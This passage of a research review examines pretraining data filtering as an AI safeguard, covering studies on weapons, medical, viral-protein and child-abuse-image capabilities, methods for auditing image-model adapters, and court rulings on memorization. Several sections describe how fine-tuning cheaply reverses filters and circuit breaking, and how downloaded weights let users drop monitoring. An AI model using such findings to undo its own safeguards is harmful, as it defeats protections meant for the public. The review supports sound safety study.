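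Both filters were very broad. The classifier returned a document to the training data only if it estimated the chance of sensitive content at about 1% or less, so a lot of harmless biology was removed too. The models therefore lost much of the indirect evidence and many component facts along with the direct examples. The result is good evidence that the knowledge depended on the removed text as a whole, but it doesn't show that the direct examples alone were essential. The researchers also released a model whose filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, and comparing it with the others could help separate the effect of losing the direct examples from the effect of losing the rest.

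### Absent or merely hidden

A low score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it has it but doesn't show it. To tell these apart, O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered one treated with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, the two kinds of model scored about equally low.

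The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model soon began answering the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model the answers, so that knowledge must still have been in the model before fine-tuning.

Next, they fine-tuned the models on the sensitive papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps, and the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the best alternatives.

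How quickly a model relearns a subject suggests whether the knowledge was hidden or missing, because exposing a stored fact takes less training than teaching a new one. If the facts are in the weights but blocked from use, a little training can remove the block and bring many of them back at once, including facts that the new training text never mentions. If the facts were never there, the model has to learn them one by one from that text, which is slower.

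Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacked the knowledge, because a badly designed attack would also be slow. A rising score doesn't always mean that a model has recovered real knowledge, either. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the papers, scores on the biology test often went up. They suspect that the false papers made the models just familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the questions. A stricter test would fine-tune a model on half of the facts and question it only on the other half, so any improvement would have to come from knowledge it already had or could infer.

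Relearning was slower than with other safeguards, but the 305 million tokens amount to only about 0.06% of the models' training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that the computing time to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining suitable text may be the greater obstacle, since the makers of the WMDP tests and datasets reported spending over $200,000 on them. That obstacle is more reassuring for scattered or secret knowledge than for knowledge in published papers.

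### Checking a reported fall of a third

Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models in a pair had the same number of documents. They report that filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions by 33% "relative", with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities.

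Accuracy actually fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is 2.9 percentage points. The researchers subtract the 25% that a model would score by guessing and then compare what is left:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

So the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which matches the reported one-third reduction. Subtracting the chance level is reasonable, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the answers right, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 23% and 44%.

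If a model can correctly answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k). By this formula, the unfiltered model could answer only about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8%. An experiment with such a low baseline can show that filtering has an effect, but not how it would affect a model that can answer most of the questions.

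The two studies agree more closely than their headline results suggest. With the same correction for guessing, the filters O'Brien and colleagues tried cut the multiple-choice advantage by 35% to 50%, and only their cloze results show the knowledge disappearing entirely.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test results can be a poor predictor of how well it filters training data. They compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful documents found with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. It took too much computation to run on everything, so they used a lighter one, which scored 0.94, and then added the better one as a second check. The two-step filter slightly raised accuracy on the weapons questions instead of reducing it. They suggest that real web pages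 differed too much from the invented test documents.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Very small models learn too little about weapons for anyone to measure what filtering removes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore used medicine as a proxy and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared two ways of filtering. Document filtering discards any document that a classifier judges to be medical. Token filtering removes only the medical words and phrases, so an article on farming can stay in the data without its sentence about food poisoning.

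They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times more computation a model trained on filtered data needs to predict medical text as well as one trained on unfiltered data. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token filtering. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

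The 7,000-fold figure is less exact than it looks, because it presumably depends on extending a fitted line beyond the data. The models in the study span about a hundredfold range of computation, so an ordinary model with a seven-thousandth of the largest one's computation would be smaller than any the researchers trained. The 30-fold figure lies within the range, and token filtering has a clear advantage at every size.

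In 2019, Radford and other OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2 on English documents and found that it had learned some basic French. A few of the documents contained scraps of French, such as an English speaker quoting a French sentence. A document filter that looked for French pages would have kept them all. No amount of English would teach a model most French words, so GPT-2 learned them through memorized exposure to these leaked examples, not recombination.

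Rathi and Radford also tested how classifier errors affect filtering by switching some of the classifier's labels at random. When there were few errors to begin with, adding even a small number made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious, but the model then also loses some harmless knowledge.

When the researchers fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, an unlearned model improved steeply almost at once, whereas the filtered ones improved gradually. One would expect this if unlearning had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept it out. The token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model to catch up with an ordinary one. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The studies used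 different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, and medicine may be harder to filter by document because people mention it in so many other contexts.

### Models of genomes and proteins

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences much as language models learn from text. Evo 2, for example, learned to predict the next letter in a strand of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. They found that the trained model predicted the genomes of such viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

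The training data did include viruses that infect bacteria, and the genomes of animals and plants. Evo 2 apparently could not combine what it had learned from these to model the excluded viruses well. This is some evidence against easy recombination, but nobody trained a matching model with the viruses included, so it is hard to say how much of the weakness came from the exclusion. In 2025, Black and colleagues improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on excluded genomes, but, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, we still don't know how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

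Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins and barely changed their performance on others. When the researchers excluded only some virus families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. The models needed examples from a family to predict its proteins well, and examples from other families could not replace them.

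Broader filtering had a larger effect, but not in proportion to the amount of data removed. In a model with 650 million weights, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) raised the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.10. Removing all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them (4.8% of the data) raised it by 0.16. Related material evidently helped the models, but much of the effect came from removing the small group of most direct examples.

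Harmless data could still restore part of a lost ability. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the filtered model's gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting mutation effects for viral proteins. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. Apparently, only some of what a model needs to predict a mutation's effects is common to all proteins, and the rest is specific to viruses.

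Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins almost completely restored what filtering had removed, for less than $80 of computing time even with the largest model. Most of the necessary sequences are public, so the difficulty of finding data offers less protection here than it might for text. Maiwald and colleagues measured prediction, and they note that no existing test links such scores to actual danger. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

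### Does filtering still work in larger models?

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the comparison to language models with up to 5 billion weights. They removed text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language from the training data but kept virology. As model size increased, the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily on the removed subjects but stayed small on others. They suggest that small models improve mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text, whereas large models gain more from learning the details of each subject.

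Rathi and Radford found the same widening gap with medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found it with proteins. A filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size while still improving. Between the smallest and largest protein models, agreement with laboratory measurements on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much without training on any viral proteins. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, a large enough filtered model might still reach it, though it would need to be larger than an unfiltered one.

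Leakage could also become more serious as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse because very capable models may be able to learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter. Roland and colleagues did not test that directly, but they did test a leaky filter on models with 800 million weights. They labelled only half of the training data, so the filter left about half of the sensitive documents in place. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did 85% of the way through its training, even though each subject made up only about 0.25% of the data before filtering.

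None of these controlled comparisons used models close in size to the leading commercial ones. Casper and colleagues cite one result from a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion weights. OpenAI researchers found a filter ineffective for it. Developers' reports often omit how much data they removed, so it is impossible to tell whether the filter failed because of the model's size or because it was too narrow.

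### Could a model work out what was removed?

People discovered every existing weapon technology without reading about it first, so some critics of filtering argue that a sufficiently capable model could do the same, starting from the ordinary science that a developer wants to keep. One reason to take this seriously is that hazardous and harmless knowledge share "vocabulary, concepts, and causal structures" (*Mark, Don't Erase*, 2026). A filter that leaves a model good at biology must also leave it many of the facts that hazardous knowledge is built from, and models can sometimes infer a fact that no training document states.

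One reply is that people needed experiments as well as thought to make these discoveries, and many of the results are measurements that nobody could have deduced beforehand. A model that has neither a laboratory nor a user with one may be able to list the possibilities without knowing which of them works. This argument is good for arbitrary details but weaker for general principles, which a model might well reconstruct.

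Rathi and Radford instead reply that a model must reason at length to derive something, which gives a monitoring system far more text in which to detect what the model is doing than a short answer from memory would. This helps only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch the monitor off.

In practice, a model would rarely need to derive facts it could look up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive papers and gave their models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still read, understand and use facts they no longer knew. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering, but fine-tuning together with supplied text defeated every combination they tried.

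Critics also conclude from this that a filter is unnecessary, because a developer already needs reliable monitoring or a model that refuses harmful requests to prevent misuse of a search tool. That seems hasty, because these safeguards can fail, and a filter still limits what a user can extract when they do. For a model with public weights, filtering may be one of the few protections that a user can't simply remove. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person can also find the information that a search tool finds, so the model provides less extra help.

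Developers could also keep the knowledge in the model and control its use. *Mark, Don't Erase* proposes putting a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training data, so that the model learns to recognize what it should refuse to discuss. The model keeps its knowledge of the surrounding science. Chen and colleagues object to marking in general because the model still learns the harmful material, and a user might extract it.

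The experiments so far can't settle whether re-derivation is a real danger, because they mostly tested recall. WMDP's questions test single facts, and O'Brien and colleagues say that causing real harm may also require abilities such as interpreting images and using tools. Carrying out a long technical task means choosing steps, noticing errors and correcting them, and a model can learn much of that from harmless work in the same field. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained could not have shown such abilities, because they had no training in following instructions and even the unfiltered one got fewer than half of the general-knowledge questions right.

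A direct test would need a much more capable filtered model, with no search tool and plenty of room to reason in writing. Researchers could ask it harmless proxy questions about the removed subject. Some answers would follow from the remaining data, while others would depend on an arbitrary measurement. If the model learned to answer only the first kind of question, it would be working the answers out. If it could also answer the second kind, a leak in the filter would be the more likely explanation.

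## How can a capability be tested when producing the content is illegal?

Researchers can't lawfully test even a filtered model directly for the ability to generate child sexual abuse material. In the United States, generating such material is illegal whatever the purpose, as Zewe explains in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation without Generation* that even a failed attempt is unlawful in several jurisdictions. It is also illegal to train the comparison model on the direct examples, so researchers can't lawfully measure r(1,1) or r(0,1), the two rates in the exposure effect. They instead test something harmless and argue that the result carries over.

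### Choosing a harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues kept the concept of a child and replaced "sexually explicit conduct" with "wearing glasses". They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognizable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. That reason is sensible, but the two combinations also differ in ways that could make one much easier for a model to produce.

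Training data contains far more direct examples of the proxy, children wearing glasses, than of the prohibited content. Many children wear glasses in ordinary photographs, whereas the audit of LAION-5B found about one suspected abuse image in 1.8 million. People of all ages also wear glasses, which encourages a model to learn glasses as a separate concept. Lawful pornography shows only adults, so a model might learn that being an adult is part of the concept, much as image models learned that being red is part of being a strawberry. Both differences make the proxy easier to produce, so a test that uses it probably overstates how well a model could assemble the prohibited content.

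The simplicity of glasses probably also makes the proxy too easy. They are small objects that always sit in the same place on a face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse material is more complex, and that their test did not cover body poses or pictures without faces. But a more complex proxy could be too hard. If the unfiltered model also failed to produce it, comparing the two models would not show the effect of filtering.

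The experiment's small scale creates a bias in the other direction. The researchers trained on at most 34 million pictures, while commercial developers use billions. The researchers expect a larger dataset to leave more pictures of children after filtering and to produce a model that generalizes better, so a commercial model might produce the proxy more easily than theirs did. Nobody knows whether the effect of scale outweighs the effect of choosing an easy proxy.

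The result also depends on who judges the pictures. The raters stood in for a perpetrator, who might insist on a photorealistic picture or a certain likeness. If, hypothetically, only one in ten of the accepted pictures met such a requirement, the filtered CC3M model's success rate would fall from about 23% to 2.3%, and the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success would rise from 12 to 129. Generating a picture takes seconds, so 129 queries would still be a minor obstacle.

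A lenient judge raises the rates of both the filtered and unfiltered models, so comparing the two rates is safer than relying on either one alone. Friedrich and colleagues did this by requiring their four classifiers to rank the models in the same order. Comparison doesn't help if the judge makes more mistakes with one model's pictures than with the other's, as may have happened when the filtered models generated pictures of children who looked about 15.

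Creţu and colleagues argue that a low number of queries can show that a defence is inadequate, but a high number can't show that it is adequate, because perpetrators may be patient and have plenty of computing power. This holds if the proxy is about as hard to produce as the prohibited content. If the proxy is easier, a filter that fails to stop it might still stop the prohibited content.

Researchers could check proxies against categories they may lawfully test. For example, they could filter violent pictures out of a training set, measure how much the model's violent output drops, and see whether a harmless proxy would have predicted the drop. If proxies matched the results in many such tests, including tests of content whose parts rarely appear together, researchers would have better reason to trust a proxy where they can't check directly.

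### Multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge

Weapons content is hard to test mostly because it is dangerous and secret, not because producing it is banned. The WMDP questions are also a harmless proxy, with similar problems. The facts they cover are probably more common in published text than the dangerous ones, so more of them will get through a filter, and the test will overstate how much dangerous knowledge remains. But if a developer designs the filter around the test's subjects, it may remove what the questions cover and leave other dangerous material, so the test would understate what the model knows.

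The multiple-choice format can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, as the biology experiment suggested. Because each question tests a single fact, the score doesn't show whether a model can combine the facts it knows. A test of recombination would need a harmless task with many steps, such as planning and correcting an ordinary laboratory procedure, and a model whose training data included the component facts but no description of the whole task.

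### Auditing an adapter without producing a picture

People who customize an image model usually train an adapter, a small file of weight changes that a user adds to the original, or base, model. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores the changes to each table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables. The rank is the width of the thin tables. At rank 16, the changes to a 1,000 by 1,000 table take up 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Adapters are easy to share, and offenders have made some that produce abuse images of particular children.

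In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, published a way to recognize such adapters without generating a picture. They call it Gaussian probing, and it has four steps:

1. Add the adapter to the base model and give the model random noise instead of a prompt.
2. Run the denoising steps, recording the activations in certain layers at each step.
3. Average the activations over all the steps and many samples of noise, without ever turning the result into a picture.
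4. Use a simple classifier, trained on adapters of known kinds, to decide what kind of adapter this average suggests.

With m samples of noise and T denoising steps, the average is

Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H(t, j),

where H(t, j) stands for the activations at step t for noise sample j. The classifier sees only Φ, which reflects how the adapter changes the model's internal processing.

The researchers first tested Gaussian probing on 2,000 adapters they had trained, half on ordinary pictures and half on adult pornography. A classifier could separate the two groups by recognizing the style of a dataset, so they also checked whether it could tell apart two datasets of the same kind. For two of the three base models, it did little better than guessing, although it easily separated ordinary pictures from pornography. A classifier using the raw weights could often tell the datasets apart whatever they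 contained. This is good evidence that Gaussian probing mostly detects content.

They then tested it on adapters specialized for child sexual abuse material. These adapters remained with organizations authorized to hold them. For comparison, they used about 1,000 ordinary and pornographic adapters from Civitai.

| Base model | Abuse adapters tested | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
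| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The upper bounds assume the adapters were a random sample of those in circulation. Outsiders can't check this because the researchers didn't disclose how they obtained the adapters, to avoid helping anyone find them.

Zewe reports that the method was "100 percent accurate" at identifying the abuse adapters. That figure is recall, the share of abuse adapters that the method found. The method also wrongly flagged up to 4.2% of the ordinary adapters, with the highest rate on FLUX.1-dev, though some of the pornographic adapters it flagged may have been real abuse adapters that nobody had recognized. If a platform screened a hypothetical 100,000 adapters, 100 of them abuse adapters, the method would at that error rate flag about 4,200 harmless adapters along with the 100, so only about one flag in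 43 would be correct. The method is useful for deciding what to investigate, but a flag alone would be weak evidence against the person who uploaded the adapter.

### Does the audit reveal origin or only ability?

Zewe describes the audit as a test of whether a model can produce abuse material, but Suriyakumar and colleagues define the target as whether someone trained the adapter directly on material from the prohibited category. The classifier, however, learned only what distinguishes known abuse adapters from ordinary and pornographic ones. An adapter that gained the same ability by recombining lawful material might produce similar activations, and the study had no such adapters for comparison. A flag therefore suggests that an adapter is specialized for the prohibited content but does not show how it acquired the ability.

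Researchers could use harmless pictures to test whether the method can tell recombination from memorized exposure. They could train some adapters on pictures of children wearing glasses, and others on separate pictures of children without glasses and adults with them. If both groups could draw a child wearing glasses equally well and the classifier could still tell the groups apart, the activations would contain information about where the ability came from.

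There is some evidence that an adapter's weights preserve traces of its training data. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined the weights without running the model at all. In a simplified case, they write an adapter's change to a table of weights as

ΔW = γ w aᵀ,

where a is the cue that activates the adapter, w is what the adapter then adds to the layer's output, and γ is the strength of the effect. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of w whatever the strength. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, did this for several layers and trained a classifier on the combined directions.

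The researchers used the age of the people in the training pictures as a harmless proxy. Their classifier distinguished adapters trained on children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Gaussian probing did slightly better on a broader test with seven kinds of subject, scoring 0.986 against 0.976. The age classifier did not confidently assign an age group to any of 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures.

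To test the proxy, Africa and colleagues trained 270 more adapters on mixtures of adult and child pictures. The classifier's score for whether an adapter had learned about children rose steadily with the share of children in the adapter's training data (a rank correlation of 0.94). This shows that the classifier can handle cases between those it was trained on, but children combined with sexual content fall outside that range, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee that the classifier would recognize that combination.

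Another test used adapters trained on other subjects, with pictures of faces added to the training data. The classifier could often detect the faces even when they made up only 5% to 10% of the pictures, with scores of 0.80 to 0.88. But the suspected abuse images in LAION-5B were more than 50,000 times rarer than that.

Neither method can yet show what data a base model learned from. An adapter is the difference between a model before and after a short round of training, so it mostly reflects that training. A base model learns from billions of items, and few base models with known training data are available for training a classifier. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave base models to future work. Even if an adapter is found to be harmless, the base model may already have had the forbidden capability.

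### Permission to run the real test

The United Kingdom has created a legal route for testing the prohibited capability itself. On 12 November 2025, Home Office minister Lord Hanson proposed a "technology testing defence" for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). Later that month, the government told the House of Lords that developers and safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for such content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Authorized testers were to include technology companies and child protection charities (CARE, *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse*, 2025).

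The proposal became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but the Act doesn't let every developer start testing. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the defence lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organizations to possess image generators made for abuse material, for purposes such as testing what they can do. The factsheet names no organization that has received permission. The law firm DWF's guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act*, says the Act is not fully in force and some provisions depend on further regulations.

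A tester without permission could try to rely on the defence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* for acts done to prevent or detect crime, but would have to prove it after being charged. The defence applies only to the new offence concerning image generators, which was not in force when the Act passed, and would not by itself cover any pictures the test produced. British permission would presumably not protect a company running the same test in the United States.

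If the permission covers generating pictures, an authorized tester could directly measure how often filtered models still produce the illegal content. The tester could also prompt the same models for pictures of a child wearing glasses and check how well the results on that proxy predict the real rate.

Such a tester might be able to estimate the exposure effect without anyone training another model on abuse images, because the earliest Stable Diffusion models were very probably trained on some. A developer could remove every suspected image it could find from the training data and train a new model with the same design and settings as one of those models. The tester could then compare the two. The rest of the training data would not match exactly if the developer no longer had the original pictures, because many of LAION's links are now dead.

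## Which legal questions depend on how the model acquired the capability?

A legal claim about a forbidden capability can concern the training data, the model, its output or what the developer said about it. How the model acquired the capability matters differently for each:

- Liability for collecting data and training on it depends on exposure. A claimant has to show that the developer copied or possessed an item, but not that the model needed it.
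- Liability for the model itself depends on origin if the law treats the model as a copy of its training data, but not if the law bans tools made for a certain purpose.
- Liability for an output usually depends on what the output shows. Copyright is the main exception, because someone who independently creates the same work does not infringe.
- Liability for a statement depends on origin if the statement was about how the model learned something.

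### Two copyright rulings from Munich

Courts have examined memorization most closely in copyright cases. In November 2025, the Munich court LG München I ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) concerns the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions with web search off, such as what the lyrics of a certain song were, and it answered with altered but clearly recognizable versions. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. The court ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex, and concluded that the models had memorized them.

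OpenAI argued that a user can provoke such answers. It gave the chatbot thirteen puzzles with one-word answers, such as another word for "without breath", and had it join the answers, which produced a mixture of lines from two of the songs. This was recombination, but the user had supplied the arrangement. The court thought the example only showed how little GEMA's simple questions had steered the model.

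Under German law, a copy is any physical record of a work that people can perceive, directly or with a device. The court held that lyrics spread across a model's weights qualify, and compared them to a song in a compressed MP3 file. GEMA did not have to identify which weights held the lyrics, and the court did not decide exactly how memorization works. An exception for text and data mining permits the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but the court held that it doesn't cover copies that remain in the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the model's answers, though it accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output.

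In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, title and general style of six songs, and the model produced music much like the originals. LG München I (2026) reasoned that many different tunes can fit the same words, so the prompt did not determine the melody. Suno objected that its model was too small to store its training data. The court replied that the model needed to have memorized only these six songs, which fits estimates of how much a model can hold. It also refused to appoint an expert on memorization, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

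GEMA submitted only one output per song, after entering the same prompt up to 176 times. The court rightly observed that repeating a prompt does not steer the model. But each prompt produced two recordings, and choosing the best of up to 352 makes a chance resemblance more likely, which could matter for a short or conventional tune. The number of attempts also led the court to reject the claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, since a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get a song whenever they want. The court still found Suno liable under a broader right to communicate works to the public.

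Neither ruling is a settled precedent. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and GEMA's lawyers, Raue (2026), said the Suno judgment was not final when the court announced it. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright, though the judges do not have to follow that opinion.

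### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) mostly in Stability AI's favour. Getty, a photo agency, abandoned its claim about training at closing submissions. There was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains.

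The main remaining copyright question in Getty's case against Stability AI was whether the company had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model itself. The judge held that it had not, because the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that there was evidence Stability AI had trained on Getty's pictures, so proof of exposure was not enough to make the model an infringing copy.

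The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says that the Suno ruling "directly contradicted" the English one. The two courts describe model weights very differently, but they also had different evidence. GEMA produced recognizable versions of particular works. Getty did not argue that the model stored its pictures, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. An English claimant who could show that a model reproduces a particular picture would therefore have a stronger case than Getty's, though perhaps not a winning one.

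In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal because no court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. In November 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week.

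### Access and independent creation in the United States

A US copyright owner without direct proof of copying usually shows that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar enough to suggest copying. The owner must also show that the defendant took protected expression rather than an idea or a fact. Independent creation is a complete defence, however close the match. But copying does not have to be conscious. In 1976, a federal court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an older hit in "My Sweet Lord".

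Finding a work in the training data is good evidence of access but weak evidence that the model needed the work. A developer that deleted every copy before training could argue independent creation, but it would also have to rule out excerpts and near-copies. Ken Liu and colleagues found that these let their models complete many deleted passages.

Training a model can infringe copyright even if its outputs don't. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training on books was fair use, a US defence for some unlicensed copying, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, although the writers had not alleged that its models gave users copies of their books. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the Munich court, which applied US law to Suno's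 training, rejected fair use for a model whose outputs reproduce the songs it learned from. Memorization can therefore weaken a developer's defence of the training.

Recombination is a good answer to the claim that an output copies a particular work if the model combined things nobody owns, such as facts, styles and common phrases. It does not excuse copies the developer made for training. It also fails if one of the combined parts is recognizable and protected. Under the European rule that the Munich court applied to Suno, even a small part of a work is protected if it expresses the author's own creativity. A model that draws a protected cartoon character wearing glasses may have recombined two concepts, but the drawing could still infringe the rights in the character.

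### Sexual images of children in US law

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show a minor. The Court had allowed earlier bans because making the pictures involved abusing real children, but it said virtual material "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". It did not rule on altered pictures of identifiable children, but remarked that they were closer to the material covered by the earlier bans.

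Under this reasoning, the legal outcome could depend on the training data. If a model needed records of real abuse to produce a picture, a prosecutor could argue that producing the picture did involve victims. That argument would be much weaker for a model that combined lawful pictures of adults and children. The Court did not have to consider such a case in 2002.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. Federal law now covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" real ones of a minor, as well as images altered to show an identifiable minor. Someone charged over an indistinguishable image generally has a defence if they can prove that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. The statute doesn't specify whether a child counts as used if their photograph was one of billions in a training set. If only abuse images count, memorized exposure could defeat the defence,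 but if ordinary family photographs also count, the defence would fail even for recombination.

The defence is unavailable for images of an identifiable minor, so how the model learned to make them does not affect the user's guilt. A separate federal offence covers obscene images of minors and expressly applies even if the minor does not exist.

Prosecutors used this obscenity offence in *United States v. Anderegg* against a Wisconsin man accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion. In February 2025, the judge dismissed the charge of private possession because the Supreme Court has protected the possession of obscene material at home since 1969. He allowed the charges of producing and distributing the images to proceed, and the prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The ruling did not depend on Stable Diffusion's training data.

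Developers can also be liable for the training images themselves, because knowingly possessing images of real abuse is a crime. The main issue is likely to be whether the developer knew. A company that gathered billions of pictures without looking at them may not have known what they contained, but one that kept using a dataset after a warning would find this harder to argue. The audit of LAION-5B could therefore be more important as evidence of what developers knew after December 2023 than as evidence of what their models had learned.

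US law also lets victims of some of these offences sue. The 2026 lawsuits against Stability AI and xAI both allege training on abuse images. For a claim based on possession, the plaintiffs would have to prove exposure and knowledge, but not that the model depended on the images. A claim that the training caused later deepfakes is harder to prove, because the companies can reply that their models would have produced the same pictures without it.

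### British and European rules on images and tools

In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making indecent photographs or "pseudo-photographs" of children. A pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, so the ban applies regardless of how the software produced the image or what data it was trained on.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating abuse images. Because the offence depends on the generator's purpose, someone who fine-tuned a model on lawful pictures so that it would combine them into abuse images could still be guilty. A general-purpose model whose training data accidentally included a few abuse images probably wouldn't qualify. Training data can still be evidence of purpose, and there would be little doubt about the purpose of an adapter trained entirely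 on abuse images.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In both cases the ban depends on what a system generates, so proving that its training data contained no such material would not by itself exempt it.

Under US federal law, it is a crime to teach someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction while intending that they use it for a violent crime, or knowing that they plan to. It makes no difference whether the model memorized the instructions or worked them out. A developer usually has no such intent, so a claim against it over dangerous knowledge would more likely be for negligence.

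### Is the harm foreseeable even with clean data?

To prove negligence, a claimant generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and that the failure caused the harm. A developer would find it hard to argue today that recombination is unforeseeable. Stability AI's founder cited the risk in 2022 to defend Stable Diffusion 2's filter, and Creţu and colleagues warned of it again in 2025. A developer that releases a model trained on lawful pornography and on pictures of children can therefore expect someone to combine them.

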